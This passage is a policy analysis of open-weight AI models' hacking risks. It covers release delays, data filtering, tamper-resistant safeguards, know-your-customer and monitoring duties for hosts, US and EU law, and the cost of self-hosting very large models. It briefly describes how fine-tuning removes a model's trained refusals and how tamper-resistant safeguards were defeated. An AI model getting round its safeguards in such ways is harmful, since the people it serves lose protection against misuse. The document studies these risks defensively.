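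All these tests measure what the model can do. Blanco (2026), citing Lambert, notes in *GLM-5.3* that as of 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

### Delay, staged access and worst-case tests

A developer that accepts the argument can delay releasing its weights, which is the simplest alternative to keeping them closed for good. How long the delay should last depends on its purpose. Two weeks may be enough to run tests, but it gives defenders little time to find flaws, write patches and persuade everyone to install them. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the closed models' lead in hacking at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry puts it at six to seven in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

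Staged access makes better use of a delay by giving selected defenders the model before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, somebody has to choose the members, and while a large American software company is easy to vet, a small hospital abroad may never hear of the programme. The defenders' advantage also ends on the day an open-weight model is released, whereas the developer of a closed model can keep vetting customers for as long as it likes.

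A developer can also test the worst case before release by training its own model for misuse, as an attacker would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it published GPT-OSS in 2025. The researchers made the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, but it still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. Such a test is more informative than counting refusals because it measures what the model can do once the refusals are removed. However, it cannot account for techniques that people invent after the release.

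### Removing dangerous knowledge

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject from scratch rather than uncover a hidden ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

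The filtered models resisted tampering more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training. Earlier work had often undone such added safeguards within a few dozen training steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, which is a serious gap for an agent with a search tool. The models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

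Another line of research tries to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated attackers during training. Their method repeatedly attacks a copy of the model with further training, measures how much harmful ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well. In simplified form, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

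$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\,\text{harm}(A(\theta))\,\big] + \lambda \cdot \text{damage}(\theta)$$

Here *A*(θ) is the model after attack *A*, and the first term is the average harmful ability over many such attacks. The second term measures how much useful ability the model has lost, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of training meant to remove them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined the method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat it. This weakness may be hard to avoid, because an attacker can try one approach after another on a private copy, while the developer has to anticipate them all before release.

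Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a frontier-sized model, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed. The previous model had scored 33%, however, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement.

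Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out of a model than knowledge of biology. A model trained without text about a pathogen lacks facts it cannot easily work out, but much of what an attacker needs is the ability to read code closely and find its flaws, which Moonshot's paying customers also want. The 81% is also the score before any further training, for which public writing about security offers plenty of material. The biology results give some hope that removal can last, but they are weak evidence about a model that still has most of the skill.

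### When another developer publishes anyway

The usual objection to withholding or delaying weights is that one developer's restraint achieves little if a rival releases a similar model. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models. The lead among them changes quickly. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 launched in July, and CAISI found that it outperformed GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 overtook both in August.

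Another Lawfare article concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that everyone will have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

Better security would help whichever side is right, and delaying release gives some time to build it. Rules that bound every developer would also address the objection to withholding weights, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has written them. The Next Web noted that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones. Graham Webster of Stanford says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Z.ai's two weeks and Moonshot's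 lost points suggest that Chinese developers will give up something for safety without such rules, although both gave up little.

The reply is strongest when the developer is a follower. If three comparable models are already public, withholding a fourth protects nobody. A leading developer can gain time for defenders by withholding its weights, and how much depends on how far behind the next developer is. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, nearly ten weeks after those of GLM-5.3. If the two models are about equally useful to an attacker, Z.ai could have gained defenders roughly those ten weeks by never publishing GLM-5.3's weights. The models' scores can't settle whether they are equally useful, because they come from different tests.

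## The case for putting duties on hosts and routers

A developer that withholds weights is solely responsible for controlling the model. Some people would share that responsibility with the companies that sell inference, because those companies can act after the weights are public. They argue mainly that the largest models need data-centre hardware, so most use of them passes through hosts and routers, which governments can regulate. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints".

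A customer also cannot train away a filter that runs on the host's servers. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that further training can remove controls inside a model, such as trained refusals, while controls outside it can persist. Such filters matter most for models that refuse little to begin with. An August article in Just Security reported that a DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests for hacking or scam assistance, while similar American models refused almost all of them.

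### From cloud computing to tokens

The idea began with proposals to monitor the training of new models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies check their customers as banks do. A company renting large amounts of computing power would give its name, proof of incorporation and a general account of its purpose. The cloud company would then look for warning signs, such as a customer that seemed to be training a model after saying it would only run one.

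*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments. A cloud company can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training or running a model and how much computing the customer has used, but it would need access to the customer's code and data to see what a model was trained on.

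Heim and colleagues excluded companies that sell ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they thought the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those companies. They planned for a few customers with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. In the token market, by contrast, if OpenRouter's 8 million developers together spend about $3 billion a year, the average is around $375 each, and much of the traffic comes from programs.

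Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement to assess how well such controls would carry over to inference. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already had the basic technology in commercial use. But the ratings assume a cooperative host and a user of low to medium ability. None was adequate against a host backed by a capable state. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

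### Identity checks

A know-your-customer check would start when a customer opens an account. The host would verify a person's identity, or a company's registration and owners, and compare the names with sanctions and export-control lists. It would check again if the customer's use changed sharply.

Regulators could limit full checks to customers who spend above a threshold, which would spare a student with $10 of credit. But an attacker could stay under the threshold by splitting work among many accounts. A threshold based on the model would be harder to evade. Anyone could buy tokens from a small model, but only verified customers could use the models best at hacking.

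Routers complicate this duty because a host's direct customer may be a router, so the host could verify its customer and still learn nothing about the person behind the request. Egan and Heim saw a similar problem with companies that rent computing and sublet it, and suggested that cloud companies investigate these sublessors where relevant. For sales of tokens, a simpler rule would require the router to verify each customer once and let every host rely on the result.

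The June export order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models shows what can happen when a provider doesn't know who its customers are. According to Khawam, Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. Ordinary identity checks might not have been enough, since a verified American company can have foreign employees, but they would have let Anthropic keep serving at least some customers.

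### Monitoring and incident reports

Under a monitoring duty, a host or router would run an automatic filter on requests and answers. A second filter or a person would review anything it flagged, and the company could then limit or close the account.

Anthropic uses a similar process against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a two-stage detector with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic gradually cuts the quotas of accounts it suspects, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

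Even an error rate that low produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Let *r* be the share of accounts that are misusing a model, *s* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged account is really misusing the model is

$$P = \frac{r s}{r s + f(1-r)}$$

Suppose one account in 10,000 is misusing a model, and the filter catches 90% of such accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Then *P* is about 8%. On a service with 8 million accounts, the filter would flag about 720 accounts that are misusing the model and 8,000 that are not. A single flag is therefore a reason to review an account rather than ban it, and somebody has to pay for the review.

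Hosts would use incident reports to tell developers about problems that developers cannot see for themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect sources of information, including abuse of comparable closed services, technical monitoring of publicly hosted versions, and shared early-warning systems. If several hosts reported the same new attack, the developer and other hosts could respond before it spread.

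In the United States, the Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would make it easier for cloud companies to report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department but would not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors are mainly concerned with Chinese customers who rent American chips they are not allowed to buy. CNAS (2026) has called for a national centre where companies can share information about AI threats. A compulsory scheme would have to define an incident carefully, since reports of every suspicious prompt would make the serious cases hard to find.

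### Shared bans

A ban by one host has little effect when 20 others sell the same model. Anthropic made this argument in October, when it urged other American model providers and cloud platforms to adopt defences like its own. It said distillation would otherwise move to services with less protection.

Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies share information to catch customers who evade the rules, while protecting privacy. Hosts could exchange coded versions of company registrations or payment details to find matches without sharing full customer records. Shared bans depend on good identity checks, because a list of email addresses would be nearly useless when anyone can make a new one.

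Shared ban lists also make mistakes more serious. If one host wrongly bans a security company, the company can buy from another, but a shared list could cut it off from every host that uses the list. A fair scheme would need a stated reason for each ban, an expiry date and a way to appeal.

### Rules on models and labels of origin

Governments could also control which models hosts may sell. Heim and colleagues wrote that a cloud company's powers might include refusing to deploy an unlicensed model. Under a milder proposal from CNAS, the Commerce Department would set best practices for security testing by cloud companies that deploy models from untrusted developers. Rules about models are easier to enforce than rules about customers because an inspector can check which models a host advertises.

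A proposal published by War on the Rocks urges Congress to begin extending software liability to the distribution of AI models, but leaves open whether sites such as Hugging Face should have to carry out basic integrity checks. Such liability could affect people who run models themselves, whom duties on hosts don't cover, but only if they download from a site subject to the law.

Any rule about particular models requires someone to know which model a product contains. A label of origin would name the base model, its developer and perhaps later modifications. For now, the label's accuracy would depend mostly on sellers telling the truth. Researchers are developing watermarks and fingerprints that could trace a modified model to its source, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that both are harder to maintain when anyone can alter the weights.

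### The House report on Chinese models

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party addressed labels in a joint report on 20 November 2026. They found first that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Their chairmen wrote that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

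The investigation took seven months and looked closely at three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

| Company | Use of Chinese models | Why it matters for tracking or dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls | It has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and has paid none |
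| DoorDash | It has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | Replacing one model could take six months, but it could drop most others almost immediately |
| Anysphere | It built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding platform, on a model from Moonshot | The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model |

Spending figures miss this use of Chinese open-weight models because the developers receive no money from it, but a host knows which model it runs, for whom and how much. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based service providers, so those providers' records could fill much of the gap. They would not cover models that a company runs entirely on its own machines.

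The committees made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several that would affect hosts. The chairmen want a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models behind a product. They would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A host serving federal contractors or critical infrastructure operators would have to document its models and perhaps run a separate service without Chinese ones.

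These recommendations mostly address dependence on China rather than misuse by customers. A bank could learn from a bill of materials that its support assistant runs on Qwen, but the document would not hinder a criminal who already knows which model he is using.

### What Washington has considered

Most of the other American proposals also focus on origin. The administration had decided against a general ban by September, but officials and members of Congress kept considering narrower measures. Neither of the bills had become law when Zhou reviewed them in mid-October. On 18 November, The Jerusalem Post published a Reuters report on the disclosure plan, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

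| Option | What it would do | Likely effect on hosts | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence for exports to a listed company | Does not by itself stop a host from running weights it has downloaded | Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is listed; no developer had been added over distillation by October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using covered models or buying software built on them | Lost sales to agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced on 1 October |
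| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Defense Department from using models from at least ten Chinese developers | A need to trace derivatives, including quantized and merged versions | Proposed |
| Public disclosure | Make companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models | More customers asking where a model came from | Under discussion in November |

The Entity List does little about published weights, as Z.ai's case shows. The list restricts what American companies may export to Z.ai, but the GLM models go from Z.ai to users in America. Further listings might make it harder for Chinese developers to train new models, and might scare off some hosts, but they would not remove any existing copy.

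Procurement limits have more effect on hosts because the government is a large customer. Section 1651 would also cover models "substantially derived" from restricted ones, so a host could not escape it by renaming a model or storing its weights in 4 bits. A company that works for the Pentagon may find it easier to drop Chinese models altogether than to separate its military and civilian work.

Official warnings, which leave the decision with each customer, are the mildest option. CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that the federal cybersecurity agency issue alerts. In September that agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory that the House committees could draw on, and Congress was advancing a bill to publicise the risks of Chinese models and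 promote American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The disclosure plan would add public embarrassment, but Reuters could not establish whether it had much support inside the administration.

### Identity checks in American law

The US government came closest to a general identity check for cloud customers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers run Customer Identification Programs. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, providers would have to verify each foreign account holder and report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks. Companies that failed to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

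The rule would probably have missed many sales of tokens. It covered computing services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. A customer who rents a server can run almost anything on it, but one who buys tokens from Kimi K3 only sends text to a program the host has chosen. A host that also rents out chips might therefore have had to check its chip customers but not its token customers.

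The proposed rule's status is unclear. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as not finalised in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal rested on two executive orders. The government has since revoked the one on AI. Later bills also suggest that no such duty was in force. In February 2026 Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring some foreign use of American cloud computing under export controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) expected that act to require more customer checks.

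BIS adopted a narrower rule in November 2026, which BIS (2026) described as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need new licences, and that companies have 90 days to obtain them for pending or ongoing sales.

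The stated target is the training of advanced models by companies from countries such as China, rather than people who buy a few million tokens to write malicious code. The government might try to apply export law to such sales, as it did with Anthropic, but an article in Lawfare argued that it was "far from clear" that remote use of a model counts as an export.

### The European Union's AI Act

European law puts its main duties on developers. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation requirements, but must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

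That exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would cross the line after about 16 trillion tokens, so the largest open-weight models may well fall under the stricter rules.

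A company that modifies a model can also become responsible as a developer. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this: the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing a large model's refusals for a few thousand dollars would fall far below that threshold.

A host that sells an unmodified model has fewer duties under these rules. According to Ansari, the Act's computing threshold does not address inference. Selling more tokens or letting an agent work longer on a task does not count toward it. The developer must report serious incidents, but may have no contact with the host where they occurred.

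### Costs, privacy and competition

Small hosts have good reason to worry about cost. Morrison Foerster called the 2024 proposal's requirements significant, and those were for cloud companies, many of them much larger than a specialist host. To reduce that cost, routers could check customers' identities for the hosts they serve, and regulators could exempt customers who use only less capable models. Exempting small hosts would be a mistake, because customers banned elsewhere could switch to them.

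The privacy problem is harder to solve. Heim and colleagues address it with information cloud companies already have, such as bills and total computing use. Those records work for identity checks, but they cannot distinguish a criminal from a security researcher who buys the same number of tokens, so a misuse filter has to read the text. A host could scan the text in memory and store only what the filter flags, which would protect most customers but break a strict promise of zero data retention. Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users more directly than monitoring training runs.

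Duties on hosts and routers could benefit incumbents, because a company that already has filters and a legal department would find them easier to meet than a host with a dozen employees. The startups that wrote to Washington in July feared that restrictions would raise their costs and strengthen the large closed developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban that month but favoured targeted controls based on a model's ability and the risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Anthropic competes with cheap open models and already pays for its own safeguards.

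Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition because it covered only very large workloads. Duties on every seller of tokens would reach much further. They would still leave more competition than a ban on the models, since any host that met them could keep selling. Governments could also help small hosts comply by paying for shared filters and identity services.

Business might also move abroad. Heim and colleagues concede that their plan needs many countries to adopt it, and moving is easier for inference than for training. A training run takes planning to move, but a customer can change hosts in minutes, and Chinese companies already sell inference on their own models. American and European governments have some influence over foreign hosts that want American chips, American or European customers, or a place on a large router. An attacker needs only one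 host that wants none of these and so could ignore those governments.

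## What it costs to serve a very large model, and who can do it

Someone who finds no willing host can still download the weights for free and run the model alone, but they must pay for the machine. A machine costs about as much per hour when it serves one person as when it serves hundreds, so the price of a token depends mostly on how many people share the machine.

### How a model produces text

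Moonshot's Kimi K2, the generation before Kimi K3, is a good example because several groups have measured or modelled its cost. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up about 500 GB. The real files are somewhat larger because developers keep some parts at higher precision.

The host first copies the weights from disk into its chips' memory. Nvidia's H200 holds 141 GB, so a standard server with eight of them holds about 1.1 terabytes, which leaves some 600 GB free once Kimi K2 is loaded. The copying takes minutes, and the weights then stay there for every later request.

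When a request arrives, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a stage engineers call prefill. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 64 billion operations, plus some extra work to relate it to earlier tokens. The chips can use each parameter they fetch for many tokens at once, so their arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs.

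While reading, the model stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts this cache at 280 MB for an 8,000-token prompt, using Kimi K2.6 as its example. At that rate, an average agent request on OpenRouter, at 86,200 tokens, needs about 3 GB.

Then the model writes its answer, a stage called decoding. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to write them in order, and the chips have to fetch the active parameters from memory again for each one. For a single user of Kimi K2, each token requires moving 16 GB and doing 64 billion operations. Eight H200s can move 16 GB in about 0.4 milliseconds but need only about 0.004 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so the parts of the chips that calculate would be idle 99% of the time.

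Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the general rule for a model that uses all its parameters for every token and runs on one chip:

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *B* the bytes the memory delivers per second, *C* the operations the chip performs per second, and *b* the number of requests it handles at once. The first term, the time needed to fetch the weights, does not depend on *b*. The chip can therefore handle more requests at once without slowing down until the second term equals the first, at *b* = *pC*/(2*B*). For an 8-bit model on an H200, this happens at about 200 requests.

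The rule gives a best case. A fetch time of 0.4 milliseconds would allow one user 2,400 tokens a second, but no host gets close to that with Kimi K2 on such a server. Chips that share a model must exchange partial results several times in each layer, and every exchange takes a few microseconds. Erdil calculated that Meta's Llama 3 70B could reach at most 234 tokens a second on H100s, the generation before the H200, with 26 chips working together; adding more would make it slower. A lone user leaves most of a machine idle because of limited memory speed, and can't get much more speed by renting a bigger machine because its chips would spend more time communicating.

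### What makes a token cheaper

Batching, or handling many users together, saves the most money. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer for each user. During the writing stage, memory traffic takes about 868 milliseconds for the weights plus half a millisecond per user for the caches. Going from 100 users to 870 therefore gives 8.7 times the output in about 1.4 times the time. Beyond roughly 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000-token prompts, the system reaches that point at about 130 users. Hosts also use idle arithmetic capacity during the writing stage to process other users' prompts.

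The mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic, so Kimi K2 needs only about a thirtieth of the operations it would need if it used all of its trillion parameters for every token. But the design makes batching less effective, because different users' tokens go to different experts. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in each layer that uses them and selects eight per token, so each expert handles only one token in 48 on average. *The qs Inequality* (2026) models this as a loss of reuse, because each expert weight the model fetches is used for only a small part of the batch instead of the whole batch, as in a conventional model.

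Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch of *b* tokens needs, if the choices are random, is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{48}\right)^{b}$$

One user needs 2% of the experts, ten simultaneous users need 19%, and a hundred need 88%. Ten users therefore cause about nine times as much expert traffic as one and save almost nothing by sharing. Beyond a hundred users, nearly all the experts are already in use, so another user adds little traffic. This makes a model like Kimi K2 cheap to run for a host with hundreds of simultaneous requests, but a company with ten employees gets little of the benefit.

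Large hosts spread the experts over many chips. Each chip then holds only a few experts, fetches far fewer weights per step, and receives the tokens that need those experts from every user of the cluster. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* describes how DeepSeek spread experts over many servers to make its batches larger. The method depends on fast links between chips, which is one reason Nvidia now sells racks of 72 directly connected chips.

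Prompt caching avoids much of the work of reading the prompt, which helps agents most. In *Agentic inference costs*, a page of benchmark results from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 costs $0.044 per million tokens on B200 chips with ordinary 8,000-token prompts and $0.007 in a test that imitates a coding agent. Most of the difference probably comes from caching.

Quantization reduces the number of bytes the chips have to move. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 would take 2 terabytes, four times as much as at 4 bits, and would not fit into a server with eight H200s.

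Hosts can also get several tokens from one pass through the weights. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in parallel and keeps those that match its own. Epoch AI estimates that this about triples writing speed for a given batch size. Total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because speculative decoding doesn't speed up reading prompts.

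### Kimi K2 on eight chips

The cost of a token follows from the price of the chips and the speed at which they produce tokens:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{hourly cost of the chips}}{\text{tokens per second} \times 3600 / 10^6}$$

Suppose eight chips rent for $3 an hour each. At 50 tokens a second, about what one person might get, they produce 180,000 tokens an hour at $133 per million tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second the cost falls to $3.33 per million, and at 20,000 it falls to $0.33.

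Actual rents are higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $4.61 an hour for an H200 in November 2026, so eight cost $36.88 an hour. The speeds come from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, which tests later versions of Kimi K2 of the same size, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. For a single user, the table assumes 105 tokens a second, the highest speed in that comparison. The last row uses the speed DeepSeek reported for its own model on eight older chips.

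| Use of eight H200s | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 105 | $98 |
| About 7 users at 88 tokens a second each | 616 | $17 |
| About 22 users at 54 tokens a second each | 1,188 | $8.60 |
| A very busy host, at DeepSeek's speed | 14,800 | $0.69 |

The rent could be well above or below the median, since Sarı found H200s advertised for anything from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, and large customers negotiate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large cloud company that owns its H200s pays $1.22 an hour for each, about a quarter of the median rent. At that price, the 22 users' tokens would cost about $2.30 per million. Filling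 the chips reduces the cost per token far more than owning them does, by a factor of more than a hundred.

### DeepSeek's own figures

Unlike most hosts, DeepSeek has published its costs. On 1 March 2025 it released figures for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models, which each have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The Decoder reported that the service processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072.

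The total cost, including the cost of reading prompts, was $0.52 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's speeds make it possible to separate the cost of writing from the cost of reading. A server wrote 14,800 tokens a second or read 73,700, which at $16 an hour comes to $0.30 per million tokens written and $0.06 per million read. At those rates, the day's tokens cost about $50,500 to write and $36,700 to read. The sum is within 0.1% of DeepSeek's total, so the figures are at least consistent with one another, though DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the totals.

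The result supports the simple formula. Twenty thousand tokens a second on eight chips is optimistic for early 2025 but not absurd, since DeepSeek reached about three quarters of that. But reaching that total meant slower output for each user. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, each received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, less than half the rate for the 22 users in the H200 test.

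DeepSeek also compared its costs with the theoretical income of $562,027 it would have earned by charging R1's list prices for every token, and calculated a profit of 545% of cost. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports DeepSeek's own warning that its actual revenue was "substantially lower", in part because it charged for only some of its services. The costs include chip rental for inference but not salaries or the training of the models. They also leave out the hours at night when DeepSeek moved servers to research, though a host with no research to do would still have to pay for those servers while they sat idle.

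Rents have risen since. At November's median of $3.92 an hour for an H100, serving the same day's traffic would have cost about $1.02 per million output tokens.

### What the 2026 benchmarks add

SemiAnalysis runs the same models on different chips and records the cost at each speed. Its headline figures divide the cost by input and output tokens combined, which makes them look very low. The last column below divides the whole cost by output tokens alone, to make the figures comparable with DeepSeek's. All the costs assume a large cloud company that owns its chips.

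| Chips running Kimi K2.5–K2.7 | Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Cost per million tokens of any kind | Cost per million output tokens, with reading included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 7 | 88 | $2.14 | $4.29 |
| H200 | about 22 | 54 | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| GB200 rack | about 27 | 141 | $0.71 | $6.35 |
| GB200 rack | about 167 | 103 | $0.33 | $3.01 |
| GB200 rack | about 1,203 | 64 | $0.06 | $0.52 |

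On the GB200s, cost falls by a factor of 12 between 27 users and 1,203, while each user's speed falls by slightly more than half. The H200 and GB200 rows are harder to compare because the GB200 tests used eight input tokens for each output token, while the H200 tests used only one. SemiAnalysis also warns that the figures for some large setups include only the chips that process input or only those that generate output, which would understate the cost.

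The busiest GB200 test happens to match DeepSeek's $0.52, at a slightly lower chip price and with more than twice as much input per answer. Epoch AI estimates that the same rack could generate 400,000 tokens a second after allowing for inefficiencies, which works out at $0.09 per million at SemiAnalysis' chip price. SemiAnalysis' measured cost implies only about 71,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI notes that its theoretical model overestimated benchmark speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less in the largest tests. So around 50 cents per million output tokens looks like a well-supported cost for a busy host with cheap chips. Ten cents looks possible, but nobody has yet shown it for a model this size under these conditions.

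Scale also lowers the cost of serving DeepSeek R1. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* reports that H100s serving about 95 users at 54 tokens a second cost $0.59 per million tokens of any kind. DeepSeek's own service cost $0.11 on similar chips, even with a higher assumed chip price. Some of the gap comes from caching and slower answers, and some from DeepSeek's cluster of 1,800 chips, which serves enough users to keep all of the model's experts in use.

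### Renting a machine or buying tokens

According to *Kimi K2 0905 API Pricing & Speed*, only one host, Novita, still offered the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 in late November 2026. It charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, or $3.10 for a million of each. A single user renting eight H200s pays $98 for about the same thing, some 32 times as much. Twenty-two busy users sharing those GPUs still pay nearly three times Novita's price. At the median rent, self-hosting would match Novita's price if the GPUs produced about 3,300 output tokens a second around the clock.

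The main difficulty in keeping a server busy is that demand varies between day and night. A company that rents a server for 24 hours a day but uses it for three pays eight times as much per token as one that keeps it busy all day. A host combines customers whose busy hours differ, and a large host always has requests to process. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the host Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or about 460 million a second.

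Price alone is thus rarely a reason to self-host a very large model. People who self-host are paying for privacy, a model that never changes, or freedom from a host's rules, and for some of them the bill is quite small. The cost per request depends on how many requests the hardware processes at once, and one person can send hundreds. Someone with a million documents to classify, or a hundred agents to run in parallel, can fill a batch alone and stop paying when the job ends.

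| Machine | Memory | Suitable model | Rent per hour | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 1.1 TB | Kimi K2 | $37 | $885 |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 TB | Kimi K3, with limited room for users | $75 | $1,790 |
| 64 B300s | 18 TB | Kimi K3, at the scale Moonshot recommends | $596 | $14,300 |

These rents are based on Sarı's November medians. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured with 22 users, the smallest of these machines generates about 100 million tokens a day, or some 77 million words. Renting it for that day costs $885, while Novita would charge around $320 for the same number of tokens. Renting is a poor bargain for a business, but a small company, a university department or a criminal group could easily afford it.

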